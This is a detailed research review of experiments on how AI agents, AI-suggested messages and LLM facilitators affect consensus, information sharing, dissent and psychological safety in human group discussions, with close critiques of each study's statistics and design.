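A single AI participant may matter less than several that respond similarly. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs. Both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, made of tangram pieces, and then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score. The human members earned more when the score was higher. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

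The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity of all 24 members' final descriptions.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large number produce agreement on the agents' terms. The idea is plausible, but the participant numbers suggest that the study ran only one group of 24 for each share of agents. A group that happens to settle early on one description will reach high agreement whatever its make-up. The significance tests can show that these groups differed, but not that other groups with the same shares would. Agreement also varied across further sessions in which a third of the members were AI. It was 0.73 when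 the agents used a weaker model and about 0.48 when the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording.

The agreement score also mixes people with agents, so a fall doesn't mean that people's descriptions became more varied. Suppose that people's descriptions have an average similarity of 0.75 to one another, as do the agents', but that a person's and an agent's have only 0.40. A group of 24 has 276 pairs. With 16 people and 8 agents, 148 of these pairs are of the same kind and 128 are mixed, so the average is

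(148 × 0.75 + 128 × 0.40) / 276 ≈ 0.59

Agreement has dropped from 0.75 to 0.59, although people are exactly as similar to one another as before.

Groups with few agents settled on descriptions that compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with 75% agents settled on lists of triangles and squares. A 0-to-1 score for the use of comparisons with real things fell from 0.80 to 0.05. The agents all ran on the same model, and their descriptions were already much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted. In the early rounds, people adapted their wording more than the agents did.

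If a model contributes the same few ideas to every discussion, several agents built on it may look like independent participants while repeating essentially one view. People may then take the repetition as a sign of what the group thinks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, people earned money for matching their partners. Debate participants are not paid to adopt the most common argument, so the agents would probably influence them less.

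Chen and colleagues adjust one measure of influence for the number of people and agents, so a score of 50% means that the average agent contributed as much as the average person. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7%, which means that the average agent used the words that later caught on about one and a half times as often as the average person when those words were new. The agents therefore accounted for roughly 44% of all those early uses, which is more than their share of the group but less than the 60.7% of the final vocabulary that the paper says they contributed.

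People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a partner's description when they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. They gave these ratings after the game, when they looked again at nine of their exchanges and guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI. The preference reversed in the group with 75% agents, but that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with the description their group had settled on than people in the group with three agents did with theirs.

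### AI text under human names

People can also bring AI into a discussion by posting text it has written for them. Other members see only a human name, and the AI's text stays in the data even when researchers remove bot messages before counting arguments.

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested four tools based on GPT-4o for helping people in online discussions: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts, and ready-made replies. In January 2025, they put 680 people in the US into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and in the others every member had one of the tools.

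All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. The conversation starters also made participation more equal. Møller and colleagues measured this by how evenly comments were spread across each group's members. Unlike the measure used in the ArgumentBot trials, this one can detect a change in balance.

People rated other members' comments as less informative and lower in quality in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters, and they gave more dislikes with all four tools. The researchers also report that people gave lower ratings to the replies they received with every tool except the ready-made replies. But after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, only the conversation starters clearly lowered these ratings, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. With feedback on drafts, ratings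 were only 0.09 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Møller and colleagues did not count distinct arguments, and longer comments could contain either more reasons or more padding. The chat assistant may have supplied some reasons, since people discussing basic income asked it for different viewpoints and for pros and cons. However, only 13–16% of comments in groups with the assistant directly overlapped with its text. If several members of a group ask the same model the same question, they may all get much the same list of arguments. The number of arguments each person raises would then increase by more than the number of distinct arguments in the group.

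Each set of ready-made replies had one that agreed with the comment, one that was neutral and one that disagreed. People chose agreement 48.6% of the time and disagreement 21.4%, whereas random picking would have given about a third each. This could mean that the suggestions pushed people towards consensus, but people may agree just as often when they write their own replies, and the published figures don't include that comparison. A reply that agrees can also add something new if it gives a reason nobody has mentioned.

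#### Suggested messages and mixed company

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025, revised 2026) describes an experiment with 711 participants in 80 sessions. In each session, people discussed a controversial political question in chat rooms that started with three or four members. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

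In two of the conditions, GPT-4o suggested a new message each time somebody posted in the room. Individual suggestions firmly supported the user's opinion. Relational suggestions also took account of the other members' opinions, and the model was told to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. Users could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it.

With both kinds of suggestion, people sent more messages but wrote fewer themselves. The reported effects imply that people without AI sent about 19 messages each. With individual suggestions they sent about 26, and with relational suggestions about 22, but in both conditions they wrote only 14 themselves, about a quarter fewer than without AI. They sent 96% of the suggestions they used unedited.

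This is the clearest case in these experiments of AI text replacing people's own writing. Huq and colleagues did not analyse which reasons the messages contained, so it is unclear whether the AI also replaced people's arguments. People may have let the AI make points they would have made anyway, or dropped points that the AI never suggested.

These messages also make the individual count harder to interpret. Someone who clicks on three suggestions may have mentioned three arguments without thinking of any of them. Researchers need a log of which messages came from the AI so that they can report the arguments in self-written messages separately. The log would still miss cases where someone reads a suggestion and then makes the same point in their own words.

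Huq and colleagues measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same room, which is higher when people gather with others who agree with them. This correlation changed little without AI or with individual suggestions. With relational suggestions, it fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, and the trend differed significantly from the one without AI. Only about 6% of participants ever changed their position, so the drop came mainly from how people sorted themselves into rooms.

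The researchers think that friendlier messages made people more willing to stay with those who disagreed. Messages were more positive when people received relational suggestions, and rooms with many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. The second link is only a correlation and barely reaches significance (p = 0.043). In another condition, people received a written instruction to acknowledge others and seek common ground, but no suggestions, and segregation did not fall. The suggestions may therefore have done something that advice alone could not. But the researchers ran that condition in May 2026, about nine months after the others, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the rest.

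A room with mixed opinions has more arguments to draw on, because its members know arguments for different sides. But suggestions that steer everyone towards common ground might discourage members from voicing sharper objections. Relational suggestions could therefore make more arguments available in a room while leading people to voice fewer of them. Counting the distinct arguments in each room, with and without the AI-written messages, would show which effect is larger.

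## Experiments in which each member holds different facts

When people post AI-written messages under their own names, it is hard to tell whose arguments a group has raised. Hidden profile tasks avoid this problem because the researchers write every relevant fact, divide the facts among the members and give the AI none, so any fact that comes up must have come from a person. Two large experiments have tested LLM facilitators in such groups. In both, groups shared more of what their members knew when an LLM addressed the whole group. Decisions improved in only one, and the extra sharing seems to explain little of that improvement.

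### How the facts are divided

Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose the host of a sporting event from three fictional cities, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. They wrote ten facts about each city, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30. The table shows the number of good points minus the number of drawbacks, first for the facts each member saw and then for all 30. Neutral facts, such as a car plant in Eldoron, count as 0.

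| Whose facts | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Red | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Orange | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Blue | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Green | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Everyone together | 7 − 1 = 6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Red, for instance, read that Eldoron was a top tourist destination with welcoming residents but high humidity. That is two advantages and one drawback, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. All five members should prefer Myloria based on their own facts, but Eldoron scores much higher once they combine them.

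Everyone knew about the humidity. Only one of Eldoron's seven good points was known to everyone, and five were each known to just one member. At least two members knew each good point about Myloria, but two of its three drawbacks were each known to only one member. A group that mostly repeats the facts its members share will therefore keep hearing reasons to choose Myloria.

Eldoron is the best choice only if every fact carries equal weight. In a separate survey, 119 people mostly agreed with the researchers about which facts were good, bad or neutral. Still, someone who cared a lot about humidity could reasonably prefer another city.

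### An exact list, with some errors in scoring

The list of facts, unlike a list of arguments, covers everything relevant that members could raise, but matching messages to it still takes judgement. Alsobay and colleagues had GPT-4o read each transcript and mark every fact that came up. Its labels exactly matched theirs for 95% of the 272 messages they had labelled by hand. In each of the other 14 messages, about 15% of the 95 that contained a fact, GPT-4o missed one fact that a person thought was implied.

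The facilitators' messages provided another check, because any fact in them should already have appeared in the chat. Only 2 of 1,133 messages contained a fact that had not.

The facts GPT-4o missed could still bias the comparison slightly. People may state their facts more explicitly when a facilitator asks them by name, which would make those facts easier for GPT-4o to detect. Five hand-labelled transcripts are too few to rule this out.

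### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues compared four conditions, with 70 or 71 groups in each. In the first, groups had no help. In the second, they saw a single message before they began, saying that people might have different information and should share it. In the third, a sixth participant acted as facilitator. In the fourth, the facilitator was GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Both kinds of facilitator were instructed to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

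| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | LLM facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra distinct facts, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member contributed a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The LLM's gain of 2.9 facts out of 30 (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 4.5 facts) is 0.61 standard deviations. Groups with the LLM also raised more facts than groups with the message or a human facilitator. The tests were one-sided, but all three differences would also be significant in two-sided tests. Members sent about the same number of messages in every condition, so groups with the LLM raised more facts per message.

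The least active member of each group contributed 0.41 more new facts with the LLM than without help, while the most active member's contribution did not detectably change. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that the LLM helped partly by raising the lowest level of participation. But only one member can be the first to raise a fact, so the members' new facts add up to the group's total. The least active member therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the group's gain of 2.9 facts. Most of the rest probably came from the three members in between.

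The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups chose Eldoron 8.6 percentage points less often with the LLM than without help (95% confidence interval from 23 points lower to 6 points higher), so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely.

This is surprising given earlier research. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies, which found that groups that pooled more unique information tended to make better decisions (r = .56). If this correlation arose entirely because pooling information improves decisions, a gain of 0.61 standard deviations should have raised the share of correct groups from 31% to about 45%.

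#### Where the extra facts went

One likely reason is that many of the extra facts were not decisive. If each group had chosen a city by adding up the points raised in its discussion, 60% of the groups without the LLM and 63% of those with it would have chosen Eldoron. The extra facts therefore hardly changed which city the discussions favoured.

How the researchers divided the facts helps to explain this. Pink and Green had no unique facts, so encouraging them to contribute could only bring in facts that someone else could also have mentioned. The five good points about Eldoron that only one person knew were divided among Red, Orange and Blue. The LLM had no information about who held which facts, and it encouraged everyone to contribute.

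It also spread the discussion more evenly over the three cities, but facts about Cragnio made no detectable difference to whether groups chose Eldoron or Myloria. Each extra point in Eldoron's favour was associated with 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each point taken off Myloria's score with roughly double the odds. A facilitator that asked what was wrong with Myloria, the favourite, might therefore have achieved more than one that asked for all the facts. These are only correlations, though, and groups that already liked Myloria may have spent more time praising it.

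Most groups also failed to use the facts they had. With the LLM, the facts members stated favoured Eldoron in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail a hidden profile task even if members exchanged every fact, because people judge new information by whether it fits what they already prefer. In an experiment they describe, 40% of groups succeeded when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. Alsobay and colleagues did not tell their facilitators to have members exchange facts first.

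### Human and AI facilitators

Groups with the LLM raised about 2.5 more facts than those with a human facilitator. One difference was that the LLM addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. It did so at least once in every group, while almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did. Calling on a stranger who has gone quiet can feel rude to a person, but this doesn't hold back an LLM. An LLM can also reread the whole chat each time it posts, which a person facilitating a fast discussion can't do.

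The LLM also gave its groups more to read, roughly 550 words compared with 80 from the human facilitators, although it sent about seven messages to their nine. This did not stop members from writing, whereas members of Parisi and colleagues' charity groups wrote fewer messages when an LLM joined in. The gain could have come from the direct questions, the running summaries or the steady reminders, which the experiment did not test separately.

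The estimated effect of the human facilitators, who were untrained, is also imprecise, ranging from about 1.2 fewer facts than without help to 2.1 more. Members of their groups saw the reminder that people might hold different information only if the facilitator passed it on. Alsobay and colleagues note that professional facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so for many groups the alternative to an LLM will be no facilitator.

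On a five-point scale, people rated the LLM 0.41 points higher than the human facilitators for drawing out information and 0.59 points higher for summarising it. They also rated it 0.38 points more distracting, although they found neither kind of facilitator very distracting. One participant credited it with getting quiet people to talk, while another felt "a bit pressured" and singled out. Ratings of the group and the task did not differ between conditions, whereas ArgumentBot made people feel they had less opportunity to take part.

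### An AI that decides when to step in

Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three to decide which of three candidates to hire for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching, funding and citations. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings and checked that they understood.

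Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. Before the discussion, however, each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate:

| Exceptional ratings seen by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Participant 1 therefore started with the right answer. If Participant 1 mentioned A's exceptional mentorship and teaching, Participant 3 would see A ahead by four to three, and Participant 2 would see A and B tied. Participant 3 could then break the tie by mentioning A's exceptional record of collaboration.

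The facilitator used two LLMs, both GPT-5. Every ten seconds, the software checked for new messages. If it found any, an evaluator scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how useful they would be at that moment. The evaluator was supposed to favour a summary when people were repeating themselves or discussing several things at once, a nudge when somebody had gone quiet, and a devil's advocate message, which made the case for another candidate, when the group was agreeing too quickly.

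If the highest-scoring intervention scored above 70, a generator wrote it. The software discarded the message if someone had posted in the meantime, so the AI sent messages only during lulls. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had an LLM that messaged each member privately, and a third had an LLM that posted to the whole group.

Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of people when the LLM wrote privately and 76% when it wrote to the whole group. Nudges reached 22% of people privately and 59% in the group.

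The table gives the results for the 46 groups in each condition. The counts of unanimous groups were calculated from the published odds ratios and confidence intervals, which are consistent with no other counts.

| | No LLM | Private LLM | Shared LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts about A raised, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups unanimous for A | 15 (32.6%) | 26 (56.5%) | 26 (56.5%) |
| Groups unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
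| Groups that did not agree | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The increase in private facts raised was significant with the shared LLM (p = 0.014) but not with the private one (p = 0.188). The researchers had preregistered these one-tailed tests, and the result for the shared LLM would also be significant in a two-tailed test. Even with the shared LLM, groups raised fewer than 40% of the private facts about A.

After adjusting for how many messages a group sent and how many different attributes it discussed, the researchers also found that members repeated the facts everyone knew about half as often with the private LLM. With the shared LLM, repetition was 38% lower, just short of statistical significance. Neither difference was significant without the adjustment. The LLM may itself have affected how many attributes people discussed, so the adjusted figures are weaker evidence of its effect than they seem.

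People rated the shared LLM higher than the private one on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of those differences were significant. The biggest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some who received private messages disliked that other members were seeing something different. As in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, facilitation did not change how people rated the group's discussion or the effort it took.

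### Better decisions or more agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by helping members agree, even if the groups that agreed were no more likely to be right. The counts suggest that much of the increase came about this way. Far more groups reached agreement when they had an LLM, including a few more that agreed on the wrong candidate. Among groups that agreed, the share choosing A rose only from 65% without an LLM to 70% with the private LLM and 68% with the shared one.

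The messages show the same pattern. For a given total number of messages, members with either kind of LLM wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. Those with the shared LLM also wrote 54% more about how to reach a decision. Members had a financial reason to agree, since each would receive a $1.50 bonus if everyone voted for the best candidate.

Compared with the groups without an LLM, 14 more groups were unanimous with the private LLM and 15 more with the shared one. In each case, 11 of the additional unanimous votes were for A. That is far better than chance, which suggests that the LLM did more than push groups into agreeing on any option. But many of the groups that failed to agree without an LLM may already have had two members in favour of A, in which case a majority vote would show a much smaller benefit. The published results don't include the individual votes, which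 would settle this.

The extra facts account for even less of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues sorted the groups by how many members could tell, from their own facts and those named in the chat, that A was best. Among groups without an LLM, 60% chose A when all three members could tell, and 25% did when only one could. If groups with the shared LLM had succeeded as often as groups without an LLM in which the same number of members could tell, about 36% would have chosen A. The extra facts therefore account for about 3 of the 24 percentage points by which the shared LLM raised the success rate. The same calculation for the private LLM gives 32%, which is no improvement.

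This estimate is rough because some categories contain only a few groups. It also omits information that people conveyed without naming an attribute, for instance by saying that A was exceptional in three areas. Still, it suggests that the LLM mostly helped groups act on what they knew. The LLM's summaries may have been especially useful because they listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had, which was what members had to compare.

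### Why the results differed

The LLM's effect on correct decisions was about 32 percentage points larger in Córdova and colleagues' experiment than in Alsobay and colleagues'. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 10 to 55 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the experiments differ in many ways, including their outcome measures.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
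|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Members' own facts favour | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| How members judge the options | By their own judgement | By counting exceptional ratings |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When the evaluator expects a message to help |
| What the AI has been given | Nothing about the facts | Names of private attributes, but no ratings |
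| Devil's advocate messages | No | Yes |
| A correct decision requires | A majority | Unanimity |

Members' starting preferences may strongly affect what a group discusses and decides. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose a pilot for an airline. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 7% of groups chose the best candidate. This rose to 26% when members disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate, and to 62% when one member did. Groups that began with a disagreement also raised 71% of the available information, compared with 54% for groups that began in agreement.

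In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, splitting members between two wrong candidates did not help groups choose the best one. But in every group with divided information that did choose the best candidate, at least two of the four members had favoured that candidate from the start. An advocate for the right option has a reason to bring up the facts that support it. A facilitator that gets everyone talking may therefore achieve more when the group includes such an advocate, as Córdova and colleagues' groups did.

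This is still a conjecture, because the earlier experiments show how starting preferences affect groups without an AI but don't show how much an AI adds. Alsobay and colleagues also didn't ask people which city they preferred before the discussion, so some members may have favoured Eldoron from the start. Their unassisted groups chose Eldoron 31% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance and much higher than the 7% in the airline experiment.

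The counting rule probably helped too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) suggest that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Córdova and colleagues' participants knew that their task had a correct answer and how to find it, whereas Alsobay and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves whether a confusing street layout mattered more than a lively nightlife.

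The LLMs also differed in the information they had about who had seen what. The shared LLM's instructions listed which attributes each member alone had seen, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. Each private LLM had the same information about the member it was helping. Alsobay and colleagues' LLM could only ask people whether they had anything to add. According to Nicholson and colleagues, telling groups who knows what is one of the few measures that have improved both information exchange and decisions.

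The devil's advocate message may also have mattered, because it directly challenged the group's favourite, and contrived dissent has improved decisions before. But more people saw the message with the shared LLM than with the private one, and the same number of groups reached the correct answer in both conditions. This is evidence against a large effect, though it is weak because the two conditions also differed in other ways. Comparing groups that received the message with groups that didn't would not help much, because the evaluator chose it for groups that were already agreeing.

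Neither experiment can isolate the effect of the newer model, the timing or the group size. Córdova and colleagues randomly varied only whether there was an LLM and whether its messages were private. Alsobay and colleagues varied the kind of help but used one version of the LLM. Researchers could test both facilitators on both tasks, with the same group size, model and outcome measure, to find out whether the task or the facilitator explains the difference. Testing the newer facilitator with and without its devil's advocate messages would then show how much those messages contribute. Alsobay and colleagues have released their experimental platform, which provides much of the necessary software.

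### From facts to arguments

These experiments provide the clearest evidence that an LLM can get people to share what they already know. ArgumentBot's groups could have raised more arguments by repeating the bot's, but a facilitator with no facts gives people nothing new to repeat. This makes it more plausible that a facilitator that focuses on process could get people to voice more of their own arguments in a debate, though neither experiment tested this.

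However, voicing an argument is harder than reporting a fact. Participants had their facts on screen throughout the discussion and only had to type them out. In a debate, people have to think of their arguments, remember them and be willing to defend them. They may well hesitate to voice an unpopular view on immigration, whereas few would be embarrassed to say that a fictional city has good public transport. Being called on by name could give them an opening or make them more uncomfortable.

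Arguments also overlap more than these facts did. Suppose one member of a group of four is silent, and a nudge raises their chance of mentioning a particular point from zero to 30%. If nobody else knows the point, the chance that it comes up at all rises by the same amount. If the other three know it too, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up rises only from 66% to 76%. Nudging quiet members will therefore add less to the range of arguments when everyone knows mostly the same ones.

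The other difference is that these tasks had a right answer, so the researchers could check whether the extra facts were useful. In a debate about values there may be no such check, and members may want different outcomes. More agreement was mostly an advantage for Córdova and colleagues' participants, who all wanted to find the same candidate. It is a doubtful benefit in a political discussion, because a facilitator that helps people settle on a position may end the discussion before some of them have raised all their objections.

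## Studies of AI dissenters, personas and other facilitators

Some AI agents object to whatever a group is about to decide. Others speak for absent people, help members agree, or encourage them to think or speak. In experiments with these agents, researchers almost never counted the arguments people raised. They measured how safe members felt about disagreeing, how satisfied they were, whether they changed their minds, how well they justified their views, or how often they asked to speak. These results can suggest whether an agent makes it easier for people to raise more arguments, but can't show that they do.

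### An AI devil's advocate

A person who plays devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. They may also become unpopular, which isn't a risk for an AI.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups where disagreement could cost a member money. They put 48 Koreans into 12 groups of four and randomly made one member of each group a "junior" and the other three "seniors". Seniors expected 20,000 won. Juniors expected 15,000, plus 5,000 if the seniors thought they had contributed well, though everyone received 20,000 in the end.

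Each group spent 20 minutes deciding whom to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The instructions encouraged seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so that the junior would start in a minority of one. In one of the two tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o joined in after every eight messages. It acknowledged the group's view and then questioned it. (The facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' hiring groups, by contrast, was supposed to play devil's advocate only when a group was agreeing too quickly.)

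| Average rating out of 7 | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly, for juniors and seniors alike. Workload and psychological safety (the feeling that one can disagree without being punished) did not change significantly. Using a model that gives less weight to extreme answers, the researchers estimated the juniors' gain in psychological safety at 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.68. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

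Lee and colleagues think the agent helped mainly by making the discussion more open, and less through the content of its counterarguments. One junior told them, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This fits the spiral of silence theory, under which people who feel less alone should be readier to speak. But a senior reported ignoring the agent more and more as the discussion went on, and another junior doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision would be the same anyway. The experiment had no condition in which the AI posted neutral messages, so any friendly interruption might have had the same effect.

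### Passing on a junior's objection

The same team designed another agent for juniors who would rather not object in public (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Amplifying Minority Voices*). An anonymous message gives little protection in a group of four, because the others can often guess who wrote it. Instead, the junior writes privately to the AI, which rewords the message and posts it as its own view. When the AI has no message to pass on, it posts a counterargument of its own, so the seniors can't tell which objections came from the junior. The paper presents the design without an experiment.

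In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) then tested it with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same roles and tasks. Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that posted only its own counterarguments, and half had one that also passed on the junior's private messages. Only the junior knew about the private channel.

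| Juniors' averages | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel made juniors feel less safe and more marginalised, the opposite of what the team had intended. Interviews suggest this was partly because seniors felt free to disregard the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hurt nobody when the AI had generated the objection itself, but when it was passing on a junior's view, the junior had to watch the group ignore it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose view it was. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait up to eight messages for the AI to post.

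Lee and colleagues report that the channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is thin. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the total includes their private messages to the AI, the group may never have seen the extra text in the juniors' own words. In any case, about 80% of all decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

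The experiment's closest measure of the range of arguments was a question about how far the group had considered diverse opinions. Juniors' ratings rose by about 1.0 point with counterarguments alone and fell by 0.3 with the private channel. Neither change is statistically significant, as both estimates have a standard error of about 0.6.

The 12 groups that had counterarguments alone are probably the same 12 as in the 2025 experiment, because the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers. If so, the good results for counterarguments come from one set of groups and haven't been repeated.

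This overlap also affects how to read the table, because the no-AI column combines juniors from both halves. If the first 12 juniors averaged 3.67 without AI, as the 2025 paper reports, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83. On these figures, safety rose by 0.41 in the first half and fell by 1.66 in the second. The second half may have started high partly by luck, but a return to the average for all 24 juniors would be a drop of only about 0.6 points, or about a third of the fall.

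The most a junior could lose in these groups was 5,000 won. Lee and colleagues suggest a private channel may still be worthwhile where open dissent brings severe punishment. They also suggest letting the sender edit the AI's wording and choose when it posts. This would remove some of the frustration but would not make seniors pay attention to an AI.

### Contrarian AI teammates

The seniors knew that the objections came from an AI. When people don't know this, an AI's dissent may be harder to ignore, but it may also feel more hostile. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes teams with undisclosed AI members that were either supportive or contrarian. In that study, contrarian agents lowered psychological safety and satisfaction with teamwork without improving creative work. The AI agents raised most of the challenges in these discussions, so a transcript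 could contain plenty of disagreement even if the people had not become more critical.

The downside seems to depend on the task. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports safety ratings from 871 people in teams of three, where AI agents filled some of the places. The table shows the ratings in standard deviations.

| Team | Creative task | Ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.16 | −0.04 |
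| Two people and a supportive AI | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | −0.66 | −0.60 |

In the creative task, teams with one contrarian AI felt 0.67 standard deviations less safe than teams of three people. In the ethics task, the difference was only 0.03, give or take about 0.35. Perhaps people expect to be challenged about ethics but want encouragement when thinking up ideas. If so, a single AI dissenter may do little harm in a political debate. Two AI dissenters did considerable harm in both tasks, but they also left one person outnumbered and without human teammates.

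The AI's aim affected how safe people felt more than its presence did. Averaged over the supportive and contrarian versions, replacing one of three people with an AI changed safety by −0.23 in the creative task and +0.16 in the ethics task, and neither change is clearly different from zero. Switching the AI from supportive to contrarian lowered safety by 0.89 in the creative task and 0.39 in the ethics task. An experiment that tested only one version could have concluded that AI teammates make people feel safer or less safe, depending on the version.

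### Speaking for people who are absent

An agent that speaks for absent people has a narrower role than a contrarian, which can object to anything, and someone has to decide who is missing. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) had GPT-4o decide. They tried their tool at a three-day student assembly on how a university should cut its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates had volunteered, so most already cared about sustainability, and the assembly included no staff or local residents.

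The delegates split into four groups to write questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour, the tool only transcribed what they said. It then used the transcript to generate three personas, each with a short biography and a perspective missing from the discussion. At least one had to have little interest in sustainability. Owners of small local businesses and university maintenance staff came up often. The delegates chose one persona and read what that person would disagree with and what the discussion had left out. The facilitator could also have the tool write a question for the panel from that persona's point of view.

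Many delegates liked the tool. One said it offered "blind spots on demand", and others found that a biography made an abstract concern feel real. After reading about Tony, a business owner, a student said that Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Delegates gave the tool an average rating of 6.16 for how well it prompted discussion of missing perspectives and 5.42 for the usefulness of its questions.

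#### Generic questions and false representation

Delegates complained that the questions were too general or repeated ones they had already written. This was partly because the researchers had told the model to keep the questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background. Better instructions might fix this without a better model.

Most of the AI's questions never reached the panel, but some did in modified form. One persona asked how the university could help small businesses adopt sustainable practices without extra costs. One group then proposed asking how smaller institutions could afford such practices, and mentioned the effect on small businesses. In a count of distinct arguments, this would be one that the AI supplied and people took up. Fulay and Roy had no comparison groups, so it is unclear whether the delegates would have thought of small businesses in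 their second half hour without the AI.

A more serious worry was that the personas might misrepresent people. One delegate feared that the tool might stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and would have preferred a plain list of missing points to an invented person. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or maintenance staff whether the personas represented them fairly, and they note that LLMs are less accurate about the opinions of minority groups. A group could therefore consider more arguments but come away with a false idea of who holds them. A list would avoid that risk but lose the biographies that some delegates found most helpful.

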